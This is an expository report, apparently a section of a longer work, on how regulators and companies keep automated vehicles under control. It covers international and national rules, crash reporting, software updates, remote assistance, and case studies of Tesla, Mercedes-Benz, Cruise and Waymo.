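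UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first worldwide regulation for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system covering the product's whole life and evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor and report on its performance after sale and fit vehicles with a safety data recorder. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

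The forum adopted identical rules under two treaties, but the treaties differ in a way that matters for control. Under the 1958 treaty, a car made in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. The authority that receives the reports may therefore be in a different country from the one where the cars have trouble. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under a 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition. Under that treaty, each government must first put the rules into its own law, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes. A UNECE official told AFP that the regulation should enter into force in January 2027, but WAM had reported that this would take about a month, so the date is somewhat uncertain.

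### Crash reports in the United States

The United States has the simplest of the three schemes and the only one fully in operation. Since 2021, NHTSA has required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which automation was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

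| What happened in the crash | Level 2 vehicle | Level 3 to 5 vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle has to be towed away | No report on this ground | Five days |
| Damage is likely to exceed $1,000 | No report on this ground | 15th of the following month |
| Damage is smaller, but the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something | No report on this ground | 15th of the following month |

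The deadlines run from the day the company receives notice, not from the day of the crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly, to include press reports and unverified complaints. But a company whose cars send back little data will still learn of crashes and report them later. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash 13 days after it happened, so under today's order a report 18 days after the crash would have been on time.

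Late or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. When a report looks serious, NHTSA can demand more information, open an investigation and seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. It generally has no licence to narrow or suspend, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

One exception is NHTSA's July 2026 decision to allow Zoox, a robotaxi company whose cars do not meet several of the standards written for ordinary vehicles, to deploy up to 2,500 of them a year for two years. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes a condition that lets NHTSA issue "Operational Authorizations" and expand them as the technology matures. This resembles the British idea of an authorisation that ministers can vary, but it applies to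 one company.

Other federal changes were still proposals in late 2026. NHTSA had proposed adapting its brake and lighting standards to driverless cars and had begun a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for a performance standard. In June it withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary federal oversight program. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July the transport secretary was still asking Congress to require safety management systems and set up national data sharing.

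### Who approves a software update

A driverless car can change its behaviour after a regulator has examined it, so it matters who checks the new version.

In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, the manufacturer must have an audited process for managing software updates and must check whether each update affects anything the regulator approved. If it does, the regulator has to extend the approval before the update is released. Otherwise the manufacturer can release it and keep a record. The regulator therefore sees the updates that the manufacturer has classified as significant, so its oversight depends heavily on that classification. An update's effects are easier to judge when it changes a braking limit than when engineers have retrained a driving program on new data, because retraining can alter behaviour in situations that nobody meant to change.

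The United States has no such approval step. NHTSA tracks an update as a recall if it corrects a safety defect, and the manufacturer can release other updates without asking the agency. If an update made a car slightly worse at detecting cyclists, NHTSA might learn of it only from crash reports.

The British Act makes the authorised company responsible for ensuring that its vehicles continue to pass the self-driving test, and this must still apply after an update. The regulations will have to specify whether the company itself decides if an updated vehicle passes.

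### What remote assistance staff can do

When a driverless car cannot work out how to proceed, it can request help from a person in a control centre. SAE distinguishes this remote assistance from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes in real time from elsewhere. Suppose a car stops at a row of traffic cones that doesn't match its map. An assistant looks at the camera images and confirms that the lane is closed, or draws a path around it. The car's software then drives that path and remains responsible for not hitting anything. The assistant usually cannot steer, or brake for a child who runs out. Video and commands take time to travel, and the assistant may be helping a different car a minute later.

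British law will reinforce this division of labour. A vehicle does not count as travelling autonomously if somebody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that relied on remote staff to catch the software's mistakes as they happened would therefore fail the self-driving test. NHTSA's proposed brake standard would also require on-board systems to control the braking of a car without pedals, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA has so far only opened a review of its guidance on remote assistance.

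A remote assistant who is properly trained, can see the scene and accepts that they are choosing the way round the cones can satisfy the tracing condition for that decision, because they understand enough and are answerable for the choice. But the car has to request help first, and it won't if it doesn't recognise the problem. In Tempe, the software never recognised that it had a problem it could not solve, so remote assistance would not have helped Herzberg unless someone had been watching. In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews, in which cars had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones.

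So for most of what a driverless car does, tracing has to lead to somebody at the company. The British Act comes close to requiring such a person, because regulations may make a company nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it gives the government, and that individual must consent. The nominee knowingly accepts a duty, as tracing requires, but the duty covers the truth of the information, not how the car drives. The company as a whole bears the rest of the responsibility. It can pay a penalty, but on the Delft account only a person can understand a system and accept responsibility for it.

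### What eleven experts found missing

Participants in a workshop at Delft reached a similar conclusion about laws that name a responsible party without ensuring that anyone acts. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports on the workshop, which brought together 11 invited experts from universities, applied research institutes, industry and government. After an introduction to meaningful human control, they split into groups to discuss where it was lacking and what their own organisations could do.

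The experts found it unclear how responsibility divides between driver and automation, especially when the system is driving but needs the person to step in. This makes fault hard to assign after a crash. It also makes a crash more likely, because the driver may be relying on the system when the system needs the driver to act. The experts distinguished nominal liability, a rule that a certain party is accountable in certain circumstances, from real responsibility, and the underlying problem can persist even when the rule is clear. They also thought that regulators interpreted vague policies in different ways and were falling behind commercial competition.

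Another complaint was that manufacturers overstate what their systems can do. Britain has since responded with regulations, set out in the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026), that reserve words such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous driving" for authorised vehicles, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison. A separate offence covers other marketing likely to make people think that an unauthorised car can drive itself. But these rules cannot do much to stop drivers from getting that impression of a Level 2 car after a month of uneventful motorway trips.

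The experts' main proposal was to replace one-off approval with continuing certification. For vehicles, this would cover software updates as well as hardware and run in near real time, so that somebody would notice any update that made a car less safe. Drivers would have regular checks that change as the software changes, modelled on the continuing training of other professionals, with more use of simulators. Calvert and Zgonnikov go further and argue that regulators can no longer assess drivers and vehicles separately.

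The proposal is sensible but ambitious. The participants said that certification still needs substantial research into how an automated vehicle ought to behave and how to assess it continuously. Nobody estimated the cost or the number of examiners. The findings summarize notes from a discussion, which recorded general agreement but did not rank the problems. They show which problems worry informed people, but not how often those problems occur. The proposal does not mention remote assistants for driverless fleets, but the same reasoning would apply to them.

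### Tolerating some gaps

Other philosophers doubt that the law should try to close every responsibility gap. John Danaher argued in 2022 that some are worth having. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody and whoever decides is left with guilt or blame. We can pretend that the choice was not tragic, make somebody bear the burden, or delegate the choice. Danaher thinks that delegating some of these choices to machines can be the best of the three because it spares people that burden, though he accepts that it has drawbacks. Peter Königs has also questioned whether responsibility gaps, where they exist, are much of a moral problem.

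Many crashes involve a moment's inattention that could have happened to almost anybody, and punishing the person may not do much good. Victims need compensation, but the law can provide it without finding a culprit. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and nobody has to prove negligence. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) suggests that the law probably excludes London's current robotaxis, because their safety drivers are supposed to monitor them. A passenger hurt in one may have to show who was at fault, but wouldn't if the car had no driver.

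The 2024 Act already allows a gap of this kind, since it replaces the driver's criminal liability with civil sanctions on the company. The criminal law mainly covers the company's disclosures to the regulator. Withholding or falsifying safety information is an offence, and a more serious one if somebody dies or is seriously injured.

Danaher's argument is weaker for choices that companies make in advance. When Ford's engineers set the speed above which cruise control ignores stationary vehicles, they made the tragic choice with time to think, consult and write down reasons, and the software only carried it out. There seems little to gain by sparing anyone responsibility for that choice. A gap in blame may be tolerable after an unforeseeable crash, but that does not make a gap in active responsibility tolerable beforehand, because then nobody is trying to prevent the next crash.

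### Do roads get safer without the driver?

A more radical claim is that human drivers make roads dangerous and that removing them matters more than any theory of control. The crashes in Philadelphia, San Antonio and Tempe give this claim some support, because in each the person at the wheel was unfit or distracted.

The best evidence on the safety of driverless cars comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In 2025 its researchers compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, driven up to January of that year, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo's own data up to September 2025, covering 127 million miles, showed a similar reduction in serious crashes. Differences this large are unlikely to come entirely from the choice of comparison.

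These results have limits. Waymo collected the data and chose the method, and its cars drove in places that the company had selected and mapped. Serious crashes are rare, so the 85 per cent rests on very few events, and deaths are rarer still. The US road death rate is roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so average traffic would produce about 1.5 deaths over 127 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as average traffic would have about a one-in-five chance of covering that distance without a death. The data also cover only one company. Robotaxi fleets in the United States and China more than doubled during 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, so the industry now differs somewhat from the one that Waymo's researchers measured.

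A good record in Phoenix may not carry over to other cities. For *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there and questioned the operators' safety claims. The committee remains unconvinced that American results will apply to London's more complex streets. Crash rates also leave out some harms, such as the delay to a patient when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without hitting anything.

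Nobody can calculate a crash rate for automated driving systems from NHTSA's crash reports, because companies do not have to report how many miles their fleets drive. The agency expects about 5,400 reports a year, including minor scrapes and crashes in which another driver was at fault. When several commenters asked for more data in 2026, NHTSA refused to add mileage and replied that its reporting order gives early warning of defects and is not meant for comparing companies.

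Control depends on whether somebody would notice if the next version of the software were worse, and could stop it. Even an excellent safety record does not show this, because the company may since have replaced the software or left the streets where the record was set. A fleet might be safe because its engineers check every change, or because nothing has yet gone badly wrong, and the crash rate could be the same in both cases. Supporters of removing the driver can fairly answer that a theory of control has its priorities wrong if it prefers more dangerous roads. But safety and control conflict less than this suggests, because on the institutional view, control requires a person at the company and an official who will know when the fleet becomes less safe, rather than a driver in the car.

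### What regulators know, and from whom

That official learns most of what they know from the company. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and it later paid a $1.5 million penalty. Investigators could discover the omission because the crash happened on a public street, with witnesses and video. A weakness that showed up only in the company's own data would have been much harder for them to find.

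In 2026 some commenters asked NHTSA to have the reports independently verified. The agency declined because it wants to hear of crashes while the evidence is fresh and thinks verification would delay the reports. It also checks the reports against police reports, press coverage and consumer complaints, and investigates where necessary. This is a reasonable defence for serious crashes, which other people tend to notice.

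NHTSA's reporting order does not cover near misses, which the agency declined to collect because of the burden on companies. The most useful warning before the Tempe crash was the operators' regular encounters with jaywalkers, and Uber would not have to report those under the current order. A system-safety engineer would say that the American feedback loop starts too late, because it begins with crashes instead of near misses.

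Other public bodies see less crash information than NHTSA does. Companies can claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA can reject the claim, but it cannot share information it has accepted as confidential, even with state governments. A state's road engineers might therefore never learn that cars keep leaving their design domain at one of the state's junctions.

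London has a similar problem. The national government decides on permits for driverless passenger services, but Transport for London, which runs the city's transport, has to consent. The Assembly committee points out that this is Transport for London's only opportunity to influence the decision, and wants applicants to present clear plans for sharing data. After consenting, Transport for London may depend on whatever data the company has promised to send.

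Several parts of the new rules would reduce this dependence. UN auditors will examine how a company manages safety, not just the results it chooses to report. British ministers will be able to demand specific documents, and Britain is also setting up an independent investigation function. These measures let the regulator ask questions the company did not expect. They also require officials who understand the answers, and most people with that expertise currently work for the companies.

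## Whether feedback from the road leads to better control

All four views rely on the same sequence. Something goes wrong on the road and somebody notices. Someone who can change the vehicle or the rules hears about it, works out the cause, and makes a change that solves the problem. Official documents and press reports cover six cases since 2020 in enough detail to test this, some of them almost day by day.

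### Two carmakers and their screens

Calvert and colleagues illustrate the two feedback routes in their diagram with two examples from 2021, Mercedes-Benz's in-car television and Tesla's video games.

Mercedes-Benz resolved its case within a month, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-931* (2021). In November 2021 a company server began offering cars a faulty configuration that left television and the internet available while the car was moving. Around the middle of the month, somebody reported the fault in one of the company's own cars in Germany. Mercedes-Benz changed its procedures to prevent the error from recurring after 16 November. On 19 November it concluded that it could not rule out a safety risk, and ten days later it filed a recall covering 227 cars in the United States. Engineers corrected the server, so no owner had to visit a dealer. The company knew of no related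 crashes.

Tesla took a year. On 24 December 2020 it sent out an update that let people play certain games while the car was in motion, after pressing a button to confirm that they were passengers. On 6 November 2021 Vince Patton, an owner from the Portland area of Oregon, complained to NHTSA. "Somebody's going to get killed," he said, in Fortune's *Tesla to disable controversial video game feature after road-safety regulators open probe* (2021). NHTSA opened an investigation on 21 December, and Tesla began sending out a software update that locked the games the next day. About 97 per cent of the cars had it a month later. (NHTSA's closing report misprints the year of the change as 2022.)

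Nearly all of that year passed before anybody complained. The fix came less than seven weeks after Patton wrote to NHTSA. Tesla told the agency that it had heard of no complaints or collisions while the games were available, but it had been logging whether anyone was in the front passenger seat. NHTSA's *Tesla Passenger Play* (2023) reports that in about a third of the trips on which somebody played in a moving car, the sensor detected no front passenger. Tesla therefore had data that pointed to the problem months before Patton found it, but either nobody there checked the data or nobody acted on it.

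Calvert and colleagues are right that one company acted on its own and the other needed pressure, but the faults also differed in kind. The Mercedes-Benz cars departed from their specification, so any employee who saw a television programme playing while the car was moving at speed would know something was wrong. The Tesla cars were doing what Tesla had designed them to do. A company's internal checks are probably much better at catching departures from a design than mistakes in the design itself, and the company may need an outsider like Patton to catch those mistakes.

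Both fixes worked because each removed the function altogether. NHTSA concluded from the Tesla case that many drivers will disregard a notice on a screen, and that preventing misuse takes a technical lock. Carmakers cannot apply that lesson as easily to a function that customers bought the car for.

### Two million cars and one update

By 2021 NHTSA was investigating why Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting stopped emergency vehicles. It widened the investigation in June 2022 and reviewed 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside 489 of them, because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash had nothing to do with the question. The other 467 fell into three groups:

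- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. Much like the human-factors researchers, NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did enough of the driving to make people confident in it, but that its checks on the driver were too weak for that level of confidence. The agency called the result a "critical safety gap".

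NHTSA began discussing its findings with Tesla on 16 October 2023, and on 12 December Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars to update their software. The update made the attention warnings larger and moved them higher on the screen in two models. The car now monitored drivers more closely just after they switched on Autopilot, and when they approached traffic lights or stop signs away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. An optional setting made accidental disengagement more obvious by turning off speed control along with steering, so that the car slowed noticeably.

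By 28 January 2026, Tesla's update had reached 2,007,492 cars, almost 99 per cent of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Garage recalls rarely reach such a high share because they depend on owners making appointments. But the figure only measures installations, and the updated cars may be no safer than before.

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla dated 6 May, gives the reasons. The agency already knew of 20 crashes in cars that had the update, spread over all three groups. Its engineers tested the update in one condition and found no difference in when the warnings started. The setting that made disengagement more obvious was off by default in the recalled cars, and a driver could change it while driving. Tesla had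 since adjusted the monitoring that follows activation. It had also released updates, separate from the recall, to reduce skidding and a type of turn-lane collision, although NHTSA had raised both problems before the recall.

The 20 crashes do not show that the update failed, because two million cars drive so far in five months that some would crash even if the update had halved the risk. A fair test requires the number of miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update, which NHTSA asked Tesla to supply week by week. The agency took about two years to establish that Autopilot had a safety problem. By early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it started reviewing the update, it appears to have published no conclusion about whether the update solved that problem.

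In the meantime, a state regulator changed what Tesla sells. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found in December 2025 that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were misleading. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla dropped Autopilot from new American cars in January. By February, Tesla had also stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Existing owners keep the software, according to AutoConnectedCar's *RIP Telsa AutoPilot* (2026), so the recalled cars on the road still have the system that NHTSA was reviewing.

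### What drivers learn from reminders

Much of Tesla's remedy consists of stronger reminders, so its value depends on how reminders affect drivers over time. Before the recall, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied this with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by following 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the volunteers covered a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention warnings, or roughly one every three miles. In 72 cases the driver responded too slowly to stop the warnings from escalating. Sixteen of those ended with the car locking the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16.

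Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26 per cent and the rate of escalations fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had become quicker at answering the reminders, but not more attentive. Cameras in the car showed that, around the time of the reminders, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did things unrelated to driving, and had both hands off the wheel as the weeks went by. The escalation rate alone would therefore have given a misleading picture of their attention.

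This feedback loop regulates the wrong quantity. The car could measure whether the driver responded, and it trained the driver to respond, but its designers wanted attention to the road, which the sensor did not measure. Ford's monitoring software had a similar flaw, since it accepted a 0.2-second glance. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, is fairly hopeful. She concludes that escalating reminders are very good at changing what drivers do, so the task is to make sure that the change is towards attention.

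The reminders were also often mistaken. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers who get this many false warnings may well come to treat them as a chore.

In the partner study, 29 volunteers each drove a Volvo for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the automation on than when driving unassisted. In two of the three groups, this distraction increased in the second half of the month. The third group drove after Volvo had improved the steering and the attention reminders. Its distraction did not rise over the month, but it was distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time throughout. By then the researchers were recruiting only people who did a lot of highway driving. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*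 suggests that this group's heavy use of the roads where the system works best could explain why they were distracted from the start. The researchers could not say whether the updates had made any difference.

Both studies were small, used older cars, and did not measure crashes. The Tesla in the first measured attention only through the steering wheel, so a car with a good camera might do better. Still, the studies show that drivers can adapt to a safety feature within weeks, which a carmaker will miss if it tests its reminders on new users for an afternoon. It is also unclear whether a bad scare would restore a driver's attention for long. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* lists the effect of system failures on trust and monitoring as an open question.

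The Delft diagram does not distinguish harmful learning like this from useful learning. Here, a feature that a designer added to increase control seems to have caused the harmful learning.

### Testing an update against old crashes

A more recent Tesla case concerns Full Self-Driving, which also requires the driver to supervise. The system is meant to detect when road conditions reduce visibility and to warn the driver. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA began investigating whether it did this reliably. In March 2026, having counted nine incidents, one of them fatal, the agency moved to an engineering analysis, the stage before a possible recall. NHTSA (2026) says it will examine whether the system recognises poor visibility early enough for the driver to respond, and will review Tesla's changes to that function.

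Tesla's update, one of those changes, might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. Nine crashes are a small sample, and any estimate of what would have happened is uncertain. But a manufacturer could quickly and cheaply estimate how many past crashes a fix would have prevented before releasing it. Uber and Volvo ran simulations of the Tempe crash for a similar purpose. In the Autopilot case, NHTSA had to ask Tesla whether it had ever calculated how many crashes the optional setting would prevent.

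### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco braked but hit a pedestrian and stopped with her underneath. Its software did not detect her there. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Companies at that time had to send NHTSA a first report of such a crash within one day. Cruise filed one-day and ten-day reports, but both omitted the dragging, and it did not correct them until the following month, according to the American Association for Justice's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024). The company had video of what happened, and employees later gave it to the authorities.

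The consequences came from several directions:

- California's Department of Motor Vehicles took away Cruise's permission to run driverless cars, saying that they were a danger to the public, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.
- About a month after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as IMPO's *Cruise to Pay $1.5M Penalty After Failing to Fully Report Crash* notes.
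- On 30 September 2024 NHTSA announced the $1.5 million penalty, together with a requirement for Cruise to submit a plan for complying with the reporting rules.
- Cruise later admitted to a federal criminal charge of submitting a false report to influence an investigation. It paid $500,000 under an agreement that lets it avoid prosecution if it keeps to the terms, which include annual reports to prosecutors, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

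The two payments come to $2 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing the permit was far more serious. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. Cruise never resumed driverless rides, so nobody found out whether the software update would have stopped a car from moving off with a person underneath it.

Supporters of the institutional view could be fairly pleased with this outcome, since an authority with the power to withdraw permission did so within weeks. But it could use that power well only once it had the full story. NHTSA's penalty came a year after the crash, too late to protect anybody from the same fault, though it may make the next company more careful about what it leaves out. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for promptly investigating itself after the false report. That probably encourages companies to admit false reports, but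 it also reduces the penalty for a false report if the company corrects it soon enough.

### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended to let children on or off. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for one, and a local television station, WXIA, broadcast the footage. Nobody was hurt. Because there was no crash, the federal reporting order did not require Waymo to tell NHTSA, which opened its investigation on 17 October in response to the television report.

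The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses, was building a better record. Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district then counted five more violations, bringing its total to 19, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. It gave the figures to NHTSA and asked Waymo not to operate around schools when children were arriving and leaving. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and "respectfully declined", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025).

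By then Waymo had found a fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then carry on. It changed the software on 17 November and said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December it notified NHTSA of a recall of 3,067 vehicles. That month it also tested its cars with the district's buses.

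On 12 January 2026 another Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) puts the school district's total by then at 24. The NTSB opened an investigation on 23 January, and in September 2026 it still described all the Austin incidents as under investigation.

Waymo could still be right that its cars do better than human drivers. Many people pass stopped school buses illegally, and 24 violations could be a low rate if Waymo's cars met thousands of buses in that time. To find out, someone would have to count the encounters in which Waymo's cars obeyed the law, and how many human drivers broke it on the same routes. But a company that says it has solved a problem is claiming more than an improvement on the average driver, and the district was entitled to expect the violations to stop.

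Unlike in the other cases, somebody independent could see within weeks whether the fix had worked. The school district had installed its cameras to catch any driver who passed a bus, and they turned out to be an excellent check on an automated fleet. The district could write letters but had no power to act on what it saw, and the bodies that could order Waymo to act had to rely on those letters for their information.

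### Where the sequence breaks

The delays below run from the first known event to the software change or recall.

| Case | How the problem came to light | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz: television while driving | Report from a company car | Under a month | Solved |
| Tesla: games while driving | An owner's complaint, then press coverage and a federal investigation | 12 months | Solved |
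| Tesla: inattention on Autopilot | Crash reports and a federal investigation | About 7½ years, counting from the 2016 Florida crash | Federal review apparently unfinished |
| Tesla: Full Self-Driving in poor visibility | Crash reports | 17 months from the first investigation to the fuller one | Update might have prevented three of nine crashes |
| Cruise: pedestrian under the car | Company video, which regulators did not get the full account of at first | About a month | Never tested in driverless service |
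| Waymo: stopped school buses | Television footage and school bus cameras | Eight weeks from the Atlanta incident | At least one more violation after the recall |

Checking whether the remedy worked is the step that fails most often. The fix clearly worked only in the two screen cases, where checking was easy because the function had been removed. In the other four, the public still can't tell whether the change made the vehicles safe enough, and in the Autopilot case that uncertainty has lasted for years. This is the biggest problem for the Delft diagram, in which a software update counts as an improvement in control once a designer has made it. System-safety engineers have a better answer, because they ask how a controller would learn that a limit was no longer being enforced, and they can ask the same about a limit that was recently repaired.

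Remedies worked when engineers removed something from the system. Their effect was doubtful when engineers tried to change how a driver pays attention or how software judges a complicated scene. The Autopilot case supports the human-factors researchers, who would have predicted that more reminders would do little for a person with nothing to do. In the school bus case, there was no driver to blame or retrain. That case supports the institutional view that a named company should answer for the driving, but it also shows that a company can do so, apparently in good faith, and still be wrong about its own fix.

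Detection was often slow, and it depended on people outside the company: one car owner, a television station and a school district. The Delft researchers' diagram rightly gives society its own route to designers and regulators, and in these cases the problems were reported that way. A system-safety engineer would call it a poor route to rely on, because nobody had given these people the job of watching automated cars, and Austin's figures exist only because its buses happened to have cameras.

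Autopilot was the only case in which diagnosis was the main delay. Tesla and its critics had known since 2016 that drivers stopped watching the road, but the regulator took a long time to show, crash by crash, that this was a defect in the car as well as a failing of the driver.

Dishonest reporting is the rarest failure in the table, appearing only at Cruise. But these cases became public because somebody noticed a problem, so the table omits faults that nobody detected and false reports that nobody exposed. It therefore probably makes detection and honesty look better than they are. It also omits faults that companies found and repaired quietly, as Mercedes-Benz might have done if the law had not required a recall. The Cruise case is the strongest argument for giving regulators evidence that does not pass through the company first. The institutional view depends on such evidence more than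 the other views do, because it gives regulators so much of the control.

Most of these gaps in checking arose because nobody had agreed before the update went out what would count as success. For Autopilot, the measure would have been the crash rate per mile with and without the new warnings, and for Waymo, the share of stopped buses that its cars passed illegally. Both companies could have collected these numbers from their own fleets, and a regulator could have asked for them on the day of the recall. NHTSA asked Tesla for them only after the remedy had been in use for almost five months.

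## How far the model must include roads, signals and other road users

The flashing lights and stop arm on a school bus are a form of traffic control. In Austin, the school district operated them but had no say over the automated vehicles' software, which failed to respond to them reliably. An engineer who models only the vehicle would record a fault in how the software interprets a scene and treat the bus as part of the surroundings. A system modeller would include the district as a body that controls traffic and needs a way to reach the company responsible for the vehicles. The choice of model affects whom designers consult and who has to act when a road changes.

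### What a road can carry

Road authorities control drivers indirectly through infrastructure. If an engineer judged overtaking to be dangerous on a stretch of road and painted a solid line there, that judgement still affects drivers ten years later. This is why Calvert and colleagues gave infrastructure its own place in the Integrated System Proximity framework. Some kinds of infrastructure used for this control are widespread, while others hardly exist outside trials.

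| Means | Whose decisions it carries | Use in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lane markings and fixed signs | Road designers and lawmakers | Everywhere, and most lane-keeping systems need the markings |
| Traffic signals and changeable signs | Signal engineers and traffic managers | Everywhere, and automated cars mostly read them with cameras |
| Wireless messages from road to vehicle | Road authorities | In service in some places, but many cars cannot receive them |
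| Traffic management centres | Staff who respond to crashes and congestion | In service, but mostly through signs and signals, with direct guidance to automated cars still largely a plan |

In Germany, for example, trailers that close motorway lanes for roadworks can broadcast a warning, which some Volkswagens receive.

The Infrastructure Support for Automated Driving levels grade roads from E to A. A level E road offers no digital support. Level D adds a digital map with the fixed signs, and level C adds live information such as changing speed limits. At level B, roadside sensors report the positions of individual vehicles. At level A, the road operator can guide vehicles directly, for instance by advising a speed or a gap. Levels A and B exist mainly on test stretches. If they become common, a traffic manager could influence a car's next manoeuvre, and the tracing condition would also have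 to cover that person.

San Francisco already uses a cruder arrangement. During an emergency, the city messages robotaxi companies to keep their cars out of an area, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Since July 2026, California law has given companies two minutes to direct their cars away after receiving such an official message.

### Who controls the second lorry

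In their study of lorry platoons, Calvert and colleagues imagine three lorries on a two-lane motorway, travelling at about 20 metres a second. The two at the back steer and keep their distance automatically. Roadworks have closed the right-hand lane. The leading driver sees them but expects the software to change lanes. A few tens of metres before the barrier, the driver loses confidence in the software and swerves left. The second lorry's software classifies the swerve as too sharp to copy and hands control to its driver, who has 1.5 seconds to react. Both following lorries hit the roadworks.

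The second driver had been monitoring properly, but Calvert and colleagues cite a simulator experiment in which 22 professional lorry drivers needed two to three seconds on average to take over even when monitoring, and more than five when not. Nobody had meaningful control of the second lorry, because its driver had too little time, the leading driver had misjudged the software, and the designers had not built it for this situation. Calvert and colleagues add that this gap in control existed before the crash, although nobody may have noticed it.

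They judge that the platoon still broadly met the tracking condition, because the lorries were following their route and staying within their design limits. This is hard to reconcile with the Delft group's analysis of the Tesla and Uber crashes, in which failing to avoid an obstacle was enough to fail the condition. They also leave the road authority out of their judgement, although the crash begins with a lane closure. A wireless warning one kilometre before the roadworks would have given every driver 50 seconds' notice.

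The road also causes the problem in their other invented case. Five lorries are heading for a seaport after weeks of road closures, and the leading driver takes an early exit to avoid the closures. Some of the following drivers take the wheel and stay on the planned route, while the rest follow the leader into a suburb and miss their delivery slot. The company blames everyone who was late. Calvert and colleagues object that the software responded to a following driver's hands on the wheel but not to the same driver's plan to stay on the motorway. Reliable information about the closures might have kept the leader on the planned route.

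Calvert and colleagues want road authorities to keep layouts and markings consistent. Where a crew has not yet repainted the lines after roadworks, a lorry can leave its operational design domain and re-enter it moments later, too quickly for the system to warn the driver. They call this "flickering" and accept that good maintenance can only reduce it. Platooning was not in full-scale operation when they wrote in 2021, and Daimler had already given up on it because the fuel savings were disappointing.

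### Pedestrians at a zebra crossing

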